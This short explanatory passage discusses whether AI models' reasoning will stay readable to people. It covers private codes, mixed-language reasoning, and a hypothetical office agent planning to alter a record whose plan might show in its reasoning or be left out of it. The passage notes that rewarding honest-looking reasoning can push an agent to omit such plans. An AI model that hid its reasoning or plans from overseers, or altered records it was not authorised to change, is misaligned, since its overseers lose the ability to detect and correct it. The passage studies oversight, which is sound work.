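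It would be more serious if a model developed a private language that helped it but that people couldn't read. The work on ciphers suggests that models don't easily learn to reason in an unfamiliar code, and mixed English and Chinese is still readable to someone who knows both. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether reasoning will stay readable. It should if the model treats its reasoning as something the Assistant is saying, but if the model treats the text as a step in a calculation, the persona gives no reason to expect ordinary language.

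If the office agent planned to alter a record, readable reasoning could reveal the plan before the agent carried it out. Rewarding the agent for using one language would make its reasoning easier to read, but the agent could still leave the plan out. If developers also rewarded reasoning that looked honest, the agent would have an incentive to omit the plan.
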